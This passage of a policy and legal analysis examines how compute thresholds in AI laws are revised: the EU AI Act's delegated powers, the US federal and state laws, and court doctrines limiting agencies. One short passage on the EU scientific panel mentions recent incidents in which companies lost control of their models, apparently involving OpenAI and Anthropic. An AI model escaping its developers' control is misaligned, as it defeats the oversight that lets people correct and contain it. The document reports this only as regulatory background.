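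## Powers to revise thresholds in current AI laws

The compute thresholds in current AI laws have no formula for updating them and no trigger for review, so they change only when an official or a legislature decides to change them. The EU's legislators gave the European Commission the power to change the EU threshold, while California's legislature kept that power and asked a state department for yearly advice. As of December 2026, neither the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP nor California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP had changed since legislators first set them.

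### What Article 51(3) asks of the Commission

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts to amend the Act's thresholds "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". A delegated act can change only non-essential parts of a law.

The word "shall" in Article 51(3) suggests a duty, and the European Commission accepts in its *General FAQ* on general-purpose models that it "must adjust this threshold when necessary". But the Commission also decides when a change is necessary, and the article sets no deadline or review interval. The Digital Services Act requires the Commission to act once the EU's population has changed by 5 per cent, so outsiders can tell whether it has failed to do so. Nobody can check a duty tied to the "state of the art" in the same way, particularly as the phrase can support raising or lowering the threshold.

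The Commission's power under Article 51(3) is also limited because only one of the two paragraphs whose thresholds it can amend contains a number. Under that paragraph, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The other paragraph classifies models by the capabilities themselves, and there the Commission can add benchmarks and indicators. If the Commission raised the number to 10^26, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would lose the presumption, but it could still be classified as posing systemic risk if its capabilities were high enough.

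### How a delegated act becomes law

The steps below follow the *Article 97* page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, which includes the July 2026 amendments.

1. The Commission drafts the act and consults experts chosen by each member state. It normally also publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment.
2. It adopts the act and immediately notifies Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments.
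3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. If both announce early that they won't object, the wait ends there.
4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. One objection is enough to stop it, but neither institution can rewrite it.

The Commission holds the power for five years from 1 August 2024. It must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the term ends, so by about the end of October 2028. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the term ends. Either can also revoke it at any time, although acts already in force would stay valid.

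This is quick compared with the export controls, where an agreed change could take fifteen months to reach American companies. If the Commission wanted the threshold to follow the largest training runs, and those grew 4.5-fold a year, the number in the act would be too low by a factor of about 1.5 after a three-month wait, or 2.1 after six months. The Commission could allow for that in advance. At the same growth rate, the largest runs would have grown about 90-fold in the three years since negotiators settled on 10^25, so nearly all the drift has come from the Commission not using its power.

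Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on how its developer counts compute. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how to estimate training compute from the hardware or from the model's architecture. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Under Article 53(5), the Commission could instead adopt a delegated act setting measurement methods for developers' technical documentation. The court ruling on Meta's and TikTok's supervision fees could encourage a developer whose model is just above the 10^25 threshold to challenge a count based only on guidelines.

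### What the Commission has done since 2025

The Commission has already changed a compute threshold that is not in the Act's text. The Act doesn't say how large a model must be to count as general-purpose, so the Commission's guidelines give an indicative figure. In the consultation that opened on 22 April 2025, the Commission suggested 10^22 FLOP. By 18 July it had raised this to 10^23, because the smaller models among its examples came from academic groups and research non-profits that the law wasn't meant to cover. It made this change without a vote in Parliament or the Council. Since the guidelines give only the Commission's own reading of the law, it can revise the figure again in the same way, and it has said that its approach may change as technology and the market evolve.

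The Commission also uses one threshold that adjusts automatically. According to its FAQ, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A third is about 7 × 10^24 FLOP for a model the size of GPT-4 and about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for one the size of Grok 3. The latter is more than the total training compute that triggers duties under the American state laws. The rule spares companies that make small changes to large models, but it also means that the exempt amount of further training grows in proportion to the original model's training compute.

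The 10^25 figure has been much harder to change. In February 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) reported that efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning were undermining the compute threshold, and described the Commission as under-resourced. That July, Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reported that the Commission would tell member states about its plan to update the threshold at the European AI Board meeting on 18 September. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

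The two groups' reasons have different legal standing. Article 51(3) does not list relief for local firms as a reason to revise the thresholds, although an increase that keeps pace with frontier models would also provide that relief.

In October 2025, soon after the planned meeting, the Commission's Joint Research Centre published six reports on general-purpose models, including the study by Erben and colleagues that recommends raising the threshold to 10^26. Four months later, the Commission drew up an internal list of priorities for the secondary legislation that would implement the Act. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the priorities included a review of the compute threshold, ranked below the procedural rules for enforcing the law on general-purpose models. The criteria for systemic risk were among the items to set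 aside, though it was unclear whether that meant no action in 2026.

A review commits the Commission to less than an amendment would. The pairing is also awkward, because a higher threshold would leave more models for the Commission to designate individually, using criteria it had just moved down its list.

Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update by 9 April 2026. He presented the question as an early test of how the Act's adaptability fits with legal predictability.

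Legislators then amended the Act in 2026 but left the compute threshold in Article 51 unchanged. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, was meant to simplify the Act and correct problems with its implementation. It entered into force on 27 July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the regulation postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, but kept the original timetable for the rules on general-purpose models. It also amended Article 97 to give the Commission new delegated powers over subjects other than the threshold.

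The omission doesn't necessarily mean that they thought 10^25 was right. Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that the Commission preferred to keep the threshold out of the wider simplification of EU digital law, since it could change the threshold itself by delegated act. That was sensible, because a delegated act is usually faster than a new regulation and doesn't invite amendments on other matters. But it also meant that the one piece of legislation available for changing the threshold in 2026 didn't address it, and the Commission had not adopted a delegated act to do so.

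### Where 10^25 stands in December 2026

The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's online text of Article 51, which includes all amendments up to 27 July 2026, gives that number and shows no amendments to the article. A delegated act adopted after that date would normally go through at least three months of scrutiny in Parliament and the Council, and the Commission's recent announcements about enforcing the Act don't mention one.

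The Commission has focused on enforcement. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned the safety and security of models, and others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. The AI Office also has a scientific panel of independent experts, appointed in June. The panel met in Brussels on 23 November to plan its first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. These topics don't include the compute threshold, although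 the Commission invited the members to propose others.

Officials would understandably give companies that had lost control of their models priority over revising the threshold. The panel had already helped draft questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents of that kind. Both companies train models far above any threshold the Commission might choose, so a revision would not affect those inquiries.

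The delay matters more for developers behind the leaders. According to a commentary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, the experts who wrote the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. Even if one company owns several of the models above 10^25, a threshold that reaches well beyond the leaders will impose duties on companies they were not designed for.

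Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. To release the older models between 10^25 and a new, higher threshold before then, the Commission has to adopt the act by about the start of May 2027, or by the start of February if Parliament or the Council takes the full six months to review it. Otherwise some companies will prepare for duties that end soon after the deadline.

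### The federal order and the American states

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* of October 2023 contained the broadest updating power of any of these instruments. Its 10^26 and 10^23 figures were stopgaps until the Commerce Secretary defined the technical conditions for reporting. The Secretary had to do so after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and then "update as needed on a regular basis". The order set no criteria for updates and did not define "regular", so the Secretary could have raised or lowered the numbers or replaced them with a different test.

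The Commerce Department came close to using the power once. In September 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that kept the threshold for training runs at 10^26 operations but raised the network-speed threshold for reporting computing clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The bureau hadn't made the rule final when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after the power was created. Because the power came from an executive order rather than a statute, the next president could end it on his first day.

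The version of California's SB 1047 that the legislature sent to the governor in 2024 included a way to update its compute threshold. Until 2027, the bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. From January 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute threshold by regulation and updated it every year, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. If the agency had missed the January 2027 date, 10^26 would have stayed in place. However, in April 2025 comments on a draft report for California's governor, Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that the bill's final draft had no updating mechanism except an adjustment for inflation.

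The description by Arnold and Bernardo fits the bill's cost test better. The $100 million figure would have changed only with inflation, and a model had to meet both the cost and compute tests to be covered. The agency therefore could not have covered a model as cheap as DeepSeek's R1, however far it lowered the compute threshold. A power to update one threshold has little effect when a second, fixed threshold determines the outcome for most models. In his veto message, Governor Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

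SB 53 returned the power to revise thresholds to California's legislature. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, the last of which includes a $500 million revenue test. The recommendations can take effect only through a new law.

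The statute gives the department more guidance on the purpose of an update than Article 51 gives the Commission. The definition of a frontier model should keep applying to models at the frontier of AI development, so the department would normally recommend a higher threshold as the largest training runs grow. The department should also follow a definition in federal law if that is consistent with the state law's purposes. It must consider input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, and prefer simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify.

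Those last preferences favour a new round number, such as 10^27, over a formula based on the largest training run, because that run may belong to a competitor that keeps its compute secret.

The legislature would be slower than the Commission even if it acted promptly. If the department recommends a change in January 2027 and the legislature passes it that year, the law would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, more than two years after the governor signed SB 53. At 4.5-fold growth a year, the compute used in the largest training runs would have grown about thirtyfold in that time.

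New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also set the threshold of 10^26 operations in their statutory definitions, so changing it ordinarily requires an amending law. Such a law can pass quickly. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models above 10^26 operations that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of Governor Hochul signing it that December, the legislature replaced the training-cost test with the $500 million revenue test but kept 10^26. The governor had made the changes a condition of her signature, which gave legislators an unusually strong reason to hurry, so a routine correction of the threshold might take much longer.

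Federal law has no compute threshold for Congress to revise. If Congress adopted the 10^26 threshold in the bipartisan House draft, California's department would have a reason to recommend keeping the state's threshold at that figure. The state threshold could then stay unchanged even after the federal one became outdated.

### Should an agency or a legislature decide?

Arnold and Bernardo, commenting in a personal capacity, make the strongest case for writing an updating power into a law from the start. They call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy", because without it a law may soon stop covering the systems legislators had in mind. They expect this to happen by default and, like Winter and Bullock, think a threshold can become too broad and too narrow at once.

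They also respond to objections. Companies fear sudden changes that upset their plans. Legislators fear that an agency will extend a law on extreme risks to ordinary chatbots, or increase the number of covered models by several orders of magnitude. An agency may also lack the staff or knowledge to revise thresholds. Their remedies are regular reviews on a known timetable, criteria and public input that the law specifies in advance, notice before a change, and an updater with enough experts. They also want the updater to be able to act between reviews.

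To prevent overreach, they suggest a purpose clause, a sentence in the law that limits what an update may do. One of their examples would confine updates to the most advanced models in at least one field, or to models that materially and substantially increase the risk of a named harm. This would stop the agency from regulating ordinary chatbots, but because the two conditions are joined by "or", the agency could still choose whether its threshold tracks the most advanced models or a fixed danger. Another example would tell the agency to exclude models that it confidently believes pose little or no material risk, which gives it a reason only to raise a threshold.

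That choice is the best argument for leaving the decision to elected legislators. Changing the threshold determines which companies face fines and which risks the public bears without special protection. If legislators haven't settled the law's purpose, an agency that raises or lowers the threshold is making policy, even if the calculation looks technical. The export controls give some support to this worry, because officials repeatedly raised the computer limit on grounds that the auditors found poorly documented, and Congress had little effect on the outcome.

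Legislatures, however, have a poor record of correcting numbers themselves, as with the merger threshold and the alternative minimum tax. New York amended its law quickly, but the law hadn't yet taken effect and the governor insisted on the change.

The European Commission has the legal authority to revise its threshold, a research centre that recommended a specific number, and support for a revision from two of the largest member states and prominent experts. But it hasn't changed the threshold in the more than two years since it received the power. So delegation isn't enough to produce updates, and the fixed timetable that Arnold and Bernardo call for looks at least as important as the power itself. A yearly duty to publish either a new threshold or its reasons for keeping the old one would have forced the Commission to answer its critics by now. California's department has that kind of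 timetable but can't act on its own findings.

The same record could also support the opposing view, since the feared overreach hasn't happened either. But this evidence is weak because most of these powers are new, and the US federal power ended before the agency had finished its first rule.

| Instrument | Who can change the number | How often | Criteria | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
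| EU AI Act, 10^25 FLOP | Commission, by delegated act; Parliament or the Council can block it | "When necessary" | Technological developments; the state of the art | None; a review was on the Commission's 2026 list of priorities |
| EU guidelines, 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models | Commission alone | As necessary | Technological, societal and market developments | Raised tenfold between consultation and adoption in 2025 |
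| US Executive Order 14110, 10^26 and 10^23 operations | Commerce Secretary, after consulting other officials | "As needed on a regular basis" | None stated | Proposed rule of 2024 kept 10^26; order revoked in January 2025 |
| California, SB 1047, 10^26 operations | Government Operations Agency, with a board's approval | Yearly from 2027 | Set out in the bill; the $100 million cost test moved only with inflation | None; vetoed in 2024 |
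| California, SB 53, 10^26 operations | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice | Yearly advice, first due by 1 January 2027 | Frontier models; federal definitions; early, simple and verifiable tests | No change to the number |
| New York, RAISE Act, 10^26 operations | Legislature, by amending the Act | When it chooses | Its own judgement | Amended in 2026; number kept |
| Illinois, SB 315, 10^26 operations | Legislature, by amending the Act | When it chooses | Its own judgement | No change; takes effect in January 2027 |

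## Legal limits on agencies that revise thresholds

In the United States, companies can challenge a revised threshold in court on several grounds, and their chances of winning depend largely on how Congress worded the agency's power to revise it.

Suppose Congress passes a law in January 2027 that requires developers to test and report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and lets the Commerce Department change that number. In early 2029 the department lowers it to 10^25, arguing that algorithmic progress of about threefold a year has cut the compute needed for the same capability roughly ninefold. A company that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations sues.

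### Where the power comes from

An agency needs a statute that lets it change the threshold. A regulation can clarify a definition in a statute but generally can't override it, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. If the statute set the threshold at 10^26 operations and gave the agency no power to revise it, a company that challenged a new threshold would win on this ground.

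The verb Congress uses also matters. In Biden v. Nebraska (2023), the Supreme Court held that a power to "waive or modify" student loan rules didn't allow the government to cancel $430 billion of debt, partly because "modify" suggests a modest change. The company could argue that a tenfold cut in the threshold is more than a modification. Congress can avoid that argument by allowing the department to "set, raise or lower" the threshold and by stating the largest change it may make at once.

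### Can Congress hand over the decision?

The company might next argue that Congress can't delegate this power. The nondelegation doctrine forbids Congress to pass on the lawmaking power the Constitution gives it. In practice, the Supreme Court allows agencies broad discretion if Congress supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. That phrase comes from J. W. Hampton v. United States (1928), in which the Court upheld a law letting the President raise or lower import duties to offset differences between American and foreign production costs. The test therefore began with a law under which an official adjusted a number in line with a measured quantity.

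In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court kept the "intelligible principle" test by six votes to three. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telecoms companies to subsidise service for rural areas, people on low incomes, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Every quarter it sets the charge as a percentage of their revenue (25.2 per cent in early 2022). Congress set no rate or cap and required only that the money be "sufficient". The challengers wanted a numerical limit. The majority replied that a $5 trillion cap would meet that demand without restraining the FCC, whereas "sufficient" bars it from collecting too much or too little.

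The majority also accepted Congress's description of the subsidised service as an "evolving" level that the FCC would review periodically. It considered such an instruction almost inevitable when technology changes, because a programme limited to landlines would have become obsolete. The same reasoning supports letting an agency update a compute threshold.

The Commerce Department would probably defeat a claim that Congress had given it too much power if the law stated a purpose, such as covering models that could help someone cause mass casualties. Its position would be weaker if the law told it only to update the number "as needed on a regular basis", the phrase in President Biden's executive order. In 1935, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the President ban certain oil shipments but gave no criterion for doing so. A bare updating clause might still survive, because only one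 other statute has ever been struck down for giving too little guidance, and courts usually look for guidance in the rest of a law. But Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power. It can give almost none to an agency defining a "country elevator", a type of grain store, but must give much more to one whose rules affect the whole economy.

Justice Gorsuch, who wrote the dissent, had argued in an earlier case that Congress must make all the relevant policy decisions and leave only the details to agencies. If a majority adopted that view, deciding whether the threshold falls as efficiency improves or rises with the frontier would probably count as a policy decision, while setting the figure for a particular year would look more like a detail. A law that states the direction would be easier to defend in court under either the majority's approach or Gorsuch's.

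Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, suggests that the Court kept the lenient test because it had already limited agencies by adopting the major questions doctrine and no longer deferring to agencies' readings of their statutes.

### Major questions

The major questions doctrine is a rule for reading statutes that requires clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims a power of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court first used the name in West Virginia v. EPA (2022). It held that a power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants didn't let the Environmental Protection Agency force a nationwide shift away from coal.

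In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that a 1977 emergency law allowing the president to "regulate" imports did not authorize the tariffs President Trump had imposed under it. Only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by an ordinary reading of the text. The major questions part of Roberts's opinion therefore has no majority, but the earlier major questions cases still bind lower courts.

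Roberts gave several reasons for doubting that Congress had granted the power. No president had used the law for tariffs in almost fifty years, and the government itself said trillions of dollars were at stake. When Congress had clearly delegated tariff powers, it had also set limits, such as a maximum of 15 per cent for 150 days.

Commerce's revision looks much less suspicious than the coal rule. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, lowering the threshold at the end of 2028 would raise the number of covered models from about 80 to about 165. That is a large increase for the regulator, but the coal case involved billions of dollars in compliance costs, and the Court used similar reasoning to block a vaccine mandate for 84 million people. More importantly, an express power to lower the threshold is the clear authorisation that courts look for. The revision would be harder to defend if developers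 that crossed the threshold needed a licence instead of having to test and report.

The legal risk also grows if the department changes the kind of test. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* imagines a law that lets Commerce set the "technical conditions" for a frontier model. Ten years later, a new kind of system reaches the frontier with little compute, and the department adds a capability test to cover it. A court that favours less regulation might decide that the phrase "technical conditions" doesn't clearly authorise such a test. If Congress wants the department to be able to replace compute as the measure, it should say so in the law.

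Roberts's point about the unused tariff power also suggests that an agency would be safer revising its threshold regularly, since a court has more reason to doubt a drastic change that follows years of inaction.

### Who decides what the law means

For forty years, the Chevron doctrine required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overturned it in Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024). Judges now interpret the statute themselves, and an agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

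Congress can still expressly tell an agency to define a term or set a number, and the court checks that the agency has stayed within its power and given adequate reasons. *Loper Bright* matters most when an agency claims that Congress gave it a power by implication. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that Congress can no longer leave the updating of definitions to agencies.

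*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a dispute about electric motors. The Department of Energy could set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 it decided that these included motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers argued that motors above one horsepower did not count as small. A court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today, a court would probably decide for itself which reading was better.

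In the threshold case, the judges would have little to interpret about the number itself, because Congress left it to the department, but they might have to decide which operations count toward it. Suppose the company's total is 3 × 10^25 operations with the compute used to generate synthetic training data, and 8 × 10^24 without it. If Congress didn't let the department set the counting method, the court would decide for itself whether generating data is part of training. A ruling that it isn't could free the company from the new duties even though the lower threshold was valid.

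### Procedure and reasons

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments, respond to them and publish a final rule. The rule usually takes effect 30 to 60 days later. The White House also reviews economically significant rules, which typically adds several months. Congress can cancel a rule by passing a resolution that the President signs, and the agency then can't issue a substantially similar one without new legislation. One cancellation could therefore block later updates to a threshold that needs regular revision.

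An agency can skip public comment or the waiting period before a rule takes effect if it has "good cause", meaning that these steps would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. The Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait in October 2023 for a rule restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Courts interpret the exception narrowly. The discovery that a small model could help design a pathogen might justify skipping public comment, but steady algorithmic progress probably wouldn't, because it has been widely known for years.

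Congress has exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions for court review. This helps explain how officials could change the limit on computer exports so quickly.

The department also has to give good reasons, because the APA tells courts to set aside "arbitrary" and "capricious" decisions. In the leading case, Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983), safety officials had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because they doubted that people would use the belts. They hadn't considered requiring airbags alone, so the Court sent the decision back to them. Under State Farm, an agency must examine the relevant evidence, consider the important aspects of the problem and connect the facts to its choice.

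This is probably the company's strongest argument. The department assumed that the compute needed falls threefold each year, but published estimates range from about threefold to sixtyfold. A tenfold fall takes 25 months at the lower rate and less than seven months at the higher one. The department would have to explain why it chose its estimate and how models between 10^25 and 10^26 relate to the harm Congress had in mind. It would also have to consider obvious alternatives, such as lighter duties for those models.

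A court wouldn't require the agency to be certain about its threshold. In Baltimore Gas v. NRDC (1983), the Supreme Court told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. But an agency would probably lose if it couldn't document how it had arrived at its figure, a problem GAO found when it reviewed the 2006 limit on computer exports.

The duty to give reasons applies equally to raising a threshold, and State Farm was about officials removing a safety rule. If the department raised the threshold to 10^27 because too many models had crossed it, a court would ask whether it had considered the risks of the models it was exempting.

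### How far the facts move during a rulemaking

Rulemaking takes from several months to several years between proposal and final rule, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it halves every 7.6 months. A threshold therefore serves its purpose less well as the gap grows between the evidence behind it and the date the rule takes effect.

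| Gap between evidence and effect | Threshold meant to hold capability constant, at threefold progress | The same, at tenfold progress | Threshold meant to follow the largest runs, at 4.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times too high | 3.2 times too high | 2.1 times too low |
| 12 months | 3 times too high | 10 times too high | 4.5 times too low |
| 18 months | 5.2 times too high | 32 times too high | 9.5 times too low |
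| 24 months | 9 times too high | 100 times too high | 20 times too low |

A gap of a year or more is realistic, since the Commerce Department hadn't finished its only rule under President Biden's order after almost fifteen months. If the department in the hypothetical case took 18 months and didn't allow for progress in the meantime, it would set the threshold at 10^25 when the right figure was about 2 × 10^24. A lawsuit could add to the delay, because a court can suspend a rule while it considers the case.

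Congress can shorten the procedure by setting a deadline or waiving public comments. It waived comments for yearly inflation adjustments to civil fines. An agency can also go through the full procedure once to fix a method and then apply the method in short notices. The FCC does this with its telecoms charge. A regulation contains the formula, which divides the expected cost of the subsidies the charge funds by telecoms companies' expected revenue. The FCC announces the result each quarter, and it takes effect after 14 days unless the FCC changes it.

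At threefold annual progress, a compute threshold would drift by only about 4 per cent in 14 days. However, the estimates behind it would be more than 14 days old, and the department would have to repeat the full procedure whenever it wanted to change the method.

### Three ways to word the power

The department's position would change if Congress had used different words. The table compares a number that the department may revise with two alternatives.

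| Wording | Nondelegation | Major questions | Interpretation without deference | Procedure and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "10^26 operations, or another amount the department sets by rule" | Low risk if the law states a purpose | Low risk for the number, higher for a new kind of test | Affects what counts as training | Full procedure; the main risk |
| "10^26 operations divided by the official index of algorithmic progress" | Very low risk if a government body calculates the index | Very low risk | Affects unclear terms in the formula | A short notice may be enough; disputes about data and arithmetic |
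| "The most advanced models" | Low to moderate risk, depending on the rest of the law | The highest risk of the three | The main risk, unless Congress lets the department define the phrase | Full procedure and reasons |

A formula is the safest option in court because Congress has made the policy decision itself. If the index reads 10, the department has to publish 10^25, much as the FTC has to publish the merger threshold that follows from GNP. A company could challenge the index but not the decision to lower the threshold. However, the department may have to publish a figure it knows is wrong. It could correct errors only if Congress gave it that power, and it would have to justify each correction.

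The statutory phrase "the most advanced models" would make it very hard to lower the threshold to 10^25. In early 2029, a model trained with that much compute would be far behind the leading models, so a court interpreting the phrase for itself would probably exclude it. Raising the threshold to keep pace with the largest training runs would fit the phrase much better. The Institute for Law & AI has also suggested that defining frontier AI could count as a major question in some regulatory contexts.

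The version of SB 1047 that California's Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also models trained with enough compute that they could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. Its coverage would have widened as methods improved, without any decision by an agency. But *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that if a federal law used such wording without expressly letting an agency set the equivalent amount of compute each year, companies could challenge the agency's figures in court. The agency could argue that the law implicitly gave it that power, and the outcome would depend on the law's wording and on the judges.

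### An index from a private body

The best-known estimates of algorithmic progress come from private researchers. A law that automatically adopted their figures would raise an issue under the private nondelegation doctrine, which restricts lawmaking by people outside government.

In Carter v. Carter Coal (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for the rest of the industry. The Court objected that private persons would be regulating companies whose interests often conflicted with their own. Four years later, it accepted a scheme in which producers proposed rules that a government agency could approve, reject or change.

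The Supreme Court applied the same distinction to the telecoms charge. A private non-profit company, owned by an association of carriers, prepares the estimates for the FCC's formula. The Court allowed this because the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its figures. It also rejected the argument that the FCC's broad power and the company's role were unlawful together, even if each was lawful alone.

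A statute that divided 10^26 by the figure Epoch AI published each year would be closer to the coal law that the Court struck down in 1936. No official could reject the figure, and Epoch AI is independent of the government, unlike the company that the FCC supervises. Developers could also argue that Epoch AI's funders or political aims create a conflict of interest.

Congress could avoid most of this risk by having the department review each year's figure and adopt or change it. The department would then have to defend the figure as its own, so it would need the data and code behind it. It couldn't avoid this review by citing the index in a regulation, because federal rules let an agency incorporate only a particular edition of an outside publication. Later editions have no legal force until the agency adopts them.

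### State law

Federal limits on delegation don't apply to state legislatures, and each state has its own limits. New York, California and Illinois haven't given an agency the power to change their thresholds, so the state limits would matter only if those states amended their laws.

In Boreali v. Axelrod (1987), New York's highest court struck down a health agency's limits on indoor smoking. The agency had weighed public health against economic interests and exempted some businesses, after the legislature had repeatedly failed to agree on a law. A New York agency that lowered a compute threshold but exempted small developers on its own initiative could face the same objection. The legislature could avoid this by writing the exemption into the statute, as it did with the $500 million revenue test.

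California's courts ask whether the legislature has settled the fundamental policy and provided safeguards against abuse. They have been fairly permissive about formulas that use outside figures. In Kugler v. Yocum (1968), the state's Supreme Court upheld a proposal to tie firefighters' pay in the city of Alhambra to average pay in the city and county of Los Angeles. Los Angeles had its own reasons not to overpay, which protected Alhambra. A compute index would offer similar protection if its publisher produced it for other purposes and had no stake in the threshold.

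California agencies must allow at least 45 days for comments and normally have to finish a rule within a year of announcing it. If progress is threefold a year, a threshold based on figures from the announcement would be out of date by no more than a factor of three when the rule is finished. Illinois courts expect the legislature to identify whom an agency may regulate, what harm it should prevent and by what means. A clear purpose clause would help meet that expectation too.

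### What the Commission may change in the EU

Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a law can give the Commission the power to supplement or amend the law's "non-essential elements". The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power. Parliament and the Council cannot delegate decisions on the essential elements.

The Court of Justice uses objective factors to decide which elements of a law are essential, so legislators can't decide this by how they label them. In Parliament v Council (2012), a case about an earlier form of delegated power, it annulled rules that allowed border guards to stop and search ships at sea. Only the legislature could make those rules, because they involved political choices that required weighing conflicting interests and could interfere seriously with fundamental rights.

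Changing the threshold in Article 51 of the EU AI Act from 10^25 to a nearby number probably doesn't change an essential element of the Act. The article expressly gives the Commission the task of amending the threshold, and either Parliament or the Council can block an amendment. Exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption, which a provider can contest for a particular model. The political choice to put extra duties on models with high-impact capabilities is made elsewhere in the Act and would stay the same.

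A very large change would be less certain to be lawful. If the threshold were 10^23 FLOP, the presumption would cover almost every provider of general-purpose models, and they could be fined up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaking the rules. If it were 10^28 FLOP, the presumption would probably cover no one for now. Either change would come close to overriding the legislature's decision to regulate some models more strictly than others.

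Lowering the threshold is legally riskier than raising it, because the Commission can't amend the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which refers to the most advanced models. Models with the capabilities of 2023 are no longer among the most advanced, so lowering the threshold to keep covering them would conflict with the definition. The Commission could defend a reduction if the leading developers started to use less training compute. It could also cite Article 51's mention of algorithmic improvements, although that wouldn't remove the conflict. No court has ruled on these questions.

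A case about vacuum cleaners supports this reading. EU law required energy labels to show how much electricity a product consumed in use, but the Commission's delegated act relied on tests with an empty dust container, and the manufacturer Dyson objected. In 2017, the Court of Justice held that measuring consumption in realistic conditions was an essential element of the law, and the General Court annulled the act the following year. The Commission's compute threshold, and any delegated act on how to count compute, would also have to serve the purpose that the legislators set.

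The Commission would take a greater legal risk if it replaced the number with a formula, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. The threshold would change without a new delegated act, so Parliament and the Council would lose their chance to object to each change. Article 51 allows the Commission to amend thresholds but doesn't mention formulas. Legislators who want a formula could avoid this risk by writing it into the Act.

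The EU also restricts private rule-making. In Meroni (1958), the Court of Justice held that the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community couldn't give private bodies wide discretion over a scrap-metal scheme. The Commission can use an outside index as evidence, but it would itself have to set the threshold.

EU courts can also rule against the Commission for failing to act, but only where the duty is clear. Legislators had required the Commission to adopt delegated acts by December 2013 with criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals. It missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and in 2015 the General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. A government trying to force a revision of the 10^25 threshold would have a much weaker case, because Article 51 of the AI Act sets no such deadline.

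## Pairing compute with capability tests

An outdated threshold does less harm if regulators use it only to choose which models to examine first. They can then use capability tests to decide which of those models need strict precautions. The EU's legislators intended something similar, as *Recital 111* of the AI Act says that benchmarks and other indicators of capability should supplement the compute threshold.

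### A cheap filter before a costly test

Heim and Koessler treat compute as a filter because they want regulators to match the burden of each duty to the quality of the evidence for it. Compute is a crude measure of danger, so it can justify light duties such as notification and testing, while more burdensome safeguards should depend on the test results. Similarly, the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and thoroughly assesses the ecological risk only if it does.

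Some precautions need to be in place before capability tests are finished. If a thief copies a model during testing, strict security afterwards is of little use. Heim and Koessler accept that a compute threshold can trigger such precautions, as long as developers can drop them when the tests show little danger.

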